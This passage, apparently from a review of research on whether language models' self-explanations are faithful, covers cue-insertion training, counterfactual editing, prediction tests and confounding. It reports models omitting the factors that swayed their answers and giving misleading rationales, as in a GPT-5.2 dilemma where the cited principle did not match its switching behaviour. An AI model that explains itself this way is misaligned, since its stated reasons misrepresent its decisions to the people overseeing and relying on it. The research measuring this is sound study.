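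*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses the same idea as a training reward. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, received a reward of 1 if they mentioned an insertion that had influenced their answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The insertions were either random words or opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Phi-CCT started near zero. On new questions, it reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen after training on random words, and 0.66 and 0.61 after training on opinions.

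After being trained only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, models could detect its influence but still didn't mention it in their explanations. Detecting a reason and disclosing it therefore seem to need separate training.

The reported size of these gains may be unreliable. The paper gives identical figures, to three decimals, for both kinds of training on opinions, so one pair may be a copying error. The influence labels also came from the models before training, so a trained model might score better partly because its decisions moved towards those labels. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use decisions from before or after training.

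The models also did not learn a general habit of disclosure. Llama trained on random words scored only 0.18 on opinions, and training it on opinions did not carry over to random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

### Predicting behaviour from explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports the most favourable results. It tests 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar records, mostly about matters such as heart disease, diabetes and income. Five predictor models were 4 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting a model's answer for the second record when they saw its explanation of its answer for the first. That is 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

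Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved.

Models often fail when they have to produce the counterfactual themselves. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven models to edit a text so that their own answer would change to a given target, then checked whether it did. On school maths problems, most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. For example, Llama 3.1 70B tried to edit a problem so that the answer would be 25, but the correct answer to its version was 22, and Llama answered 26. This may be a failure of arithmetic rather than self-knowledge, and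 the edits usually worked on other tasks, such as judging sentiment.

### Where the findings conflict

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit one of the three strongest factors.

The disagreement about whether larger models are more faithful is harder to resolve. Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones had higher Phi-CCT. In *Walk the Talk?*, the older GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on both tasks, and the small Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score on the social bias task, 0.81. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds steady improvement with size in the Qwen 3 family but no clear trend among proprietary models.

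Part of this is due to differences between the measures. There is no reason for a model's explanations to omit the influence of random words, while the social-bias questions involve traits that developers train models to treat carefully. GPT-4o lost points largely because its explanations didn't mention that these traits made it decline to choose. The intervals are also wide and overlap, so the ranking of models on social bias may be due to chance.

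The studies also disagree about which subjects models explain most faithfully. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations were least useful for predicting answers to moral dilemmas (6% of the possible improvement) and most useful for diabetes (43%). The paper describes this as consistent with *Walk the Talk?*, but all three models in *Walk the Talk?* scored higher on social bias than on medicine. The correlation used to score them may overstate the faithfulness of the social-bias explanations, because those questions contain details such as time and place that neither affect the answer nor appear in the explanation, and each one counts as agreement.

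### Factors that usually occur together

Confounding can distort a self-explanation in the same way that it distorts a correlational score. Suppose a model recommends advisers based on a client's assets but cites the client's age, because older clients tend to be richer. Changing the age while keeping the assets fixed would not change the recommendation, so the necessity test can detect this mistake.

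If a sufficiency test gives the model only the client's age, the model may infer the client's assets from it and recommend the same adviser as it does from the full profile. Age would then get a high sufficiency score, even though the model does not use it when the profile states the assets.

The necessity test can also make a correct explanation look wrong if the model infers a deleted fact from the rest of the text. This may have happened in *Walk the Talk?* with a medical question that describes a patient as anorexic. All three models cited the anorexia in every explanation, but deleting it had almost no effect (0.04 at most). The remaining text still included the details that the patient called herself fat and refused meals.

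Phi-CCT avoids most confounding because the researchers choose the inserted words at random. For the same reason, it can't show whether a model cites one ordinary fact in a question instead of another. The prediction test can show this only in pairs of records that differ in just one of the two facts, but its overall gain also includes pairs that differ in both.

These interventions on the input don't show why a correct explanation is correct. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model may name the right factor by coincidence if it was trained both to solve problems sensibly and to give explanations that people find plausible. Its training would then have caused both the decision and the explanation, and the model could explain the decision correctly without any information about how it reached it.

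*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether models have knowledge of their own reasons by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that gave the same answer. Depending on the family, a model's own explanations provided 30% to 36% of the possible improvement, and the substitutes provided 28% to 33%. The difference of 2 to 4 points is evidence that models have some knowledge of their own reasons, but explanations from models without access to those reasons provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.
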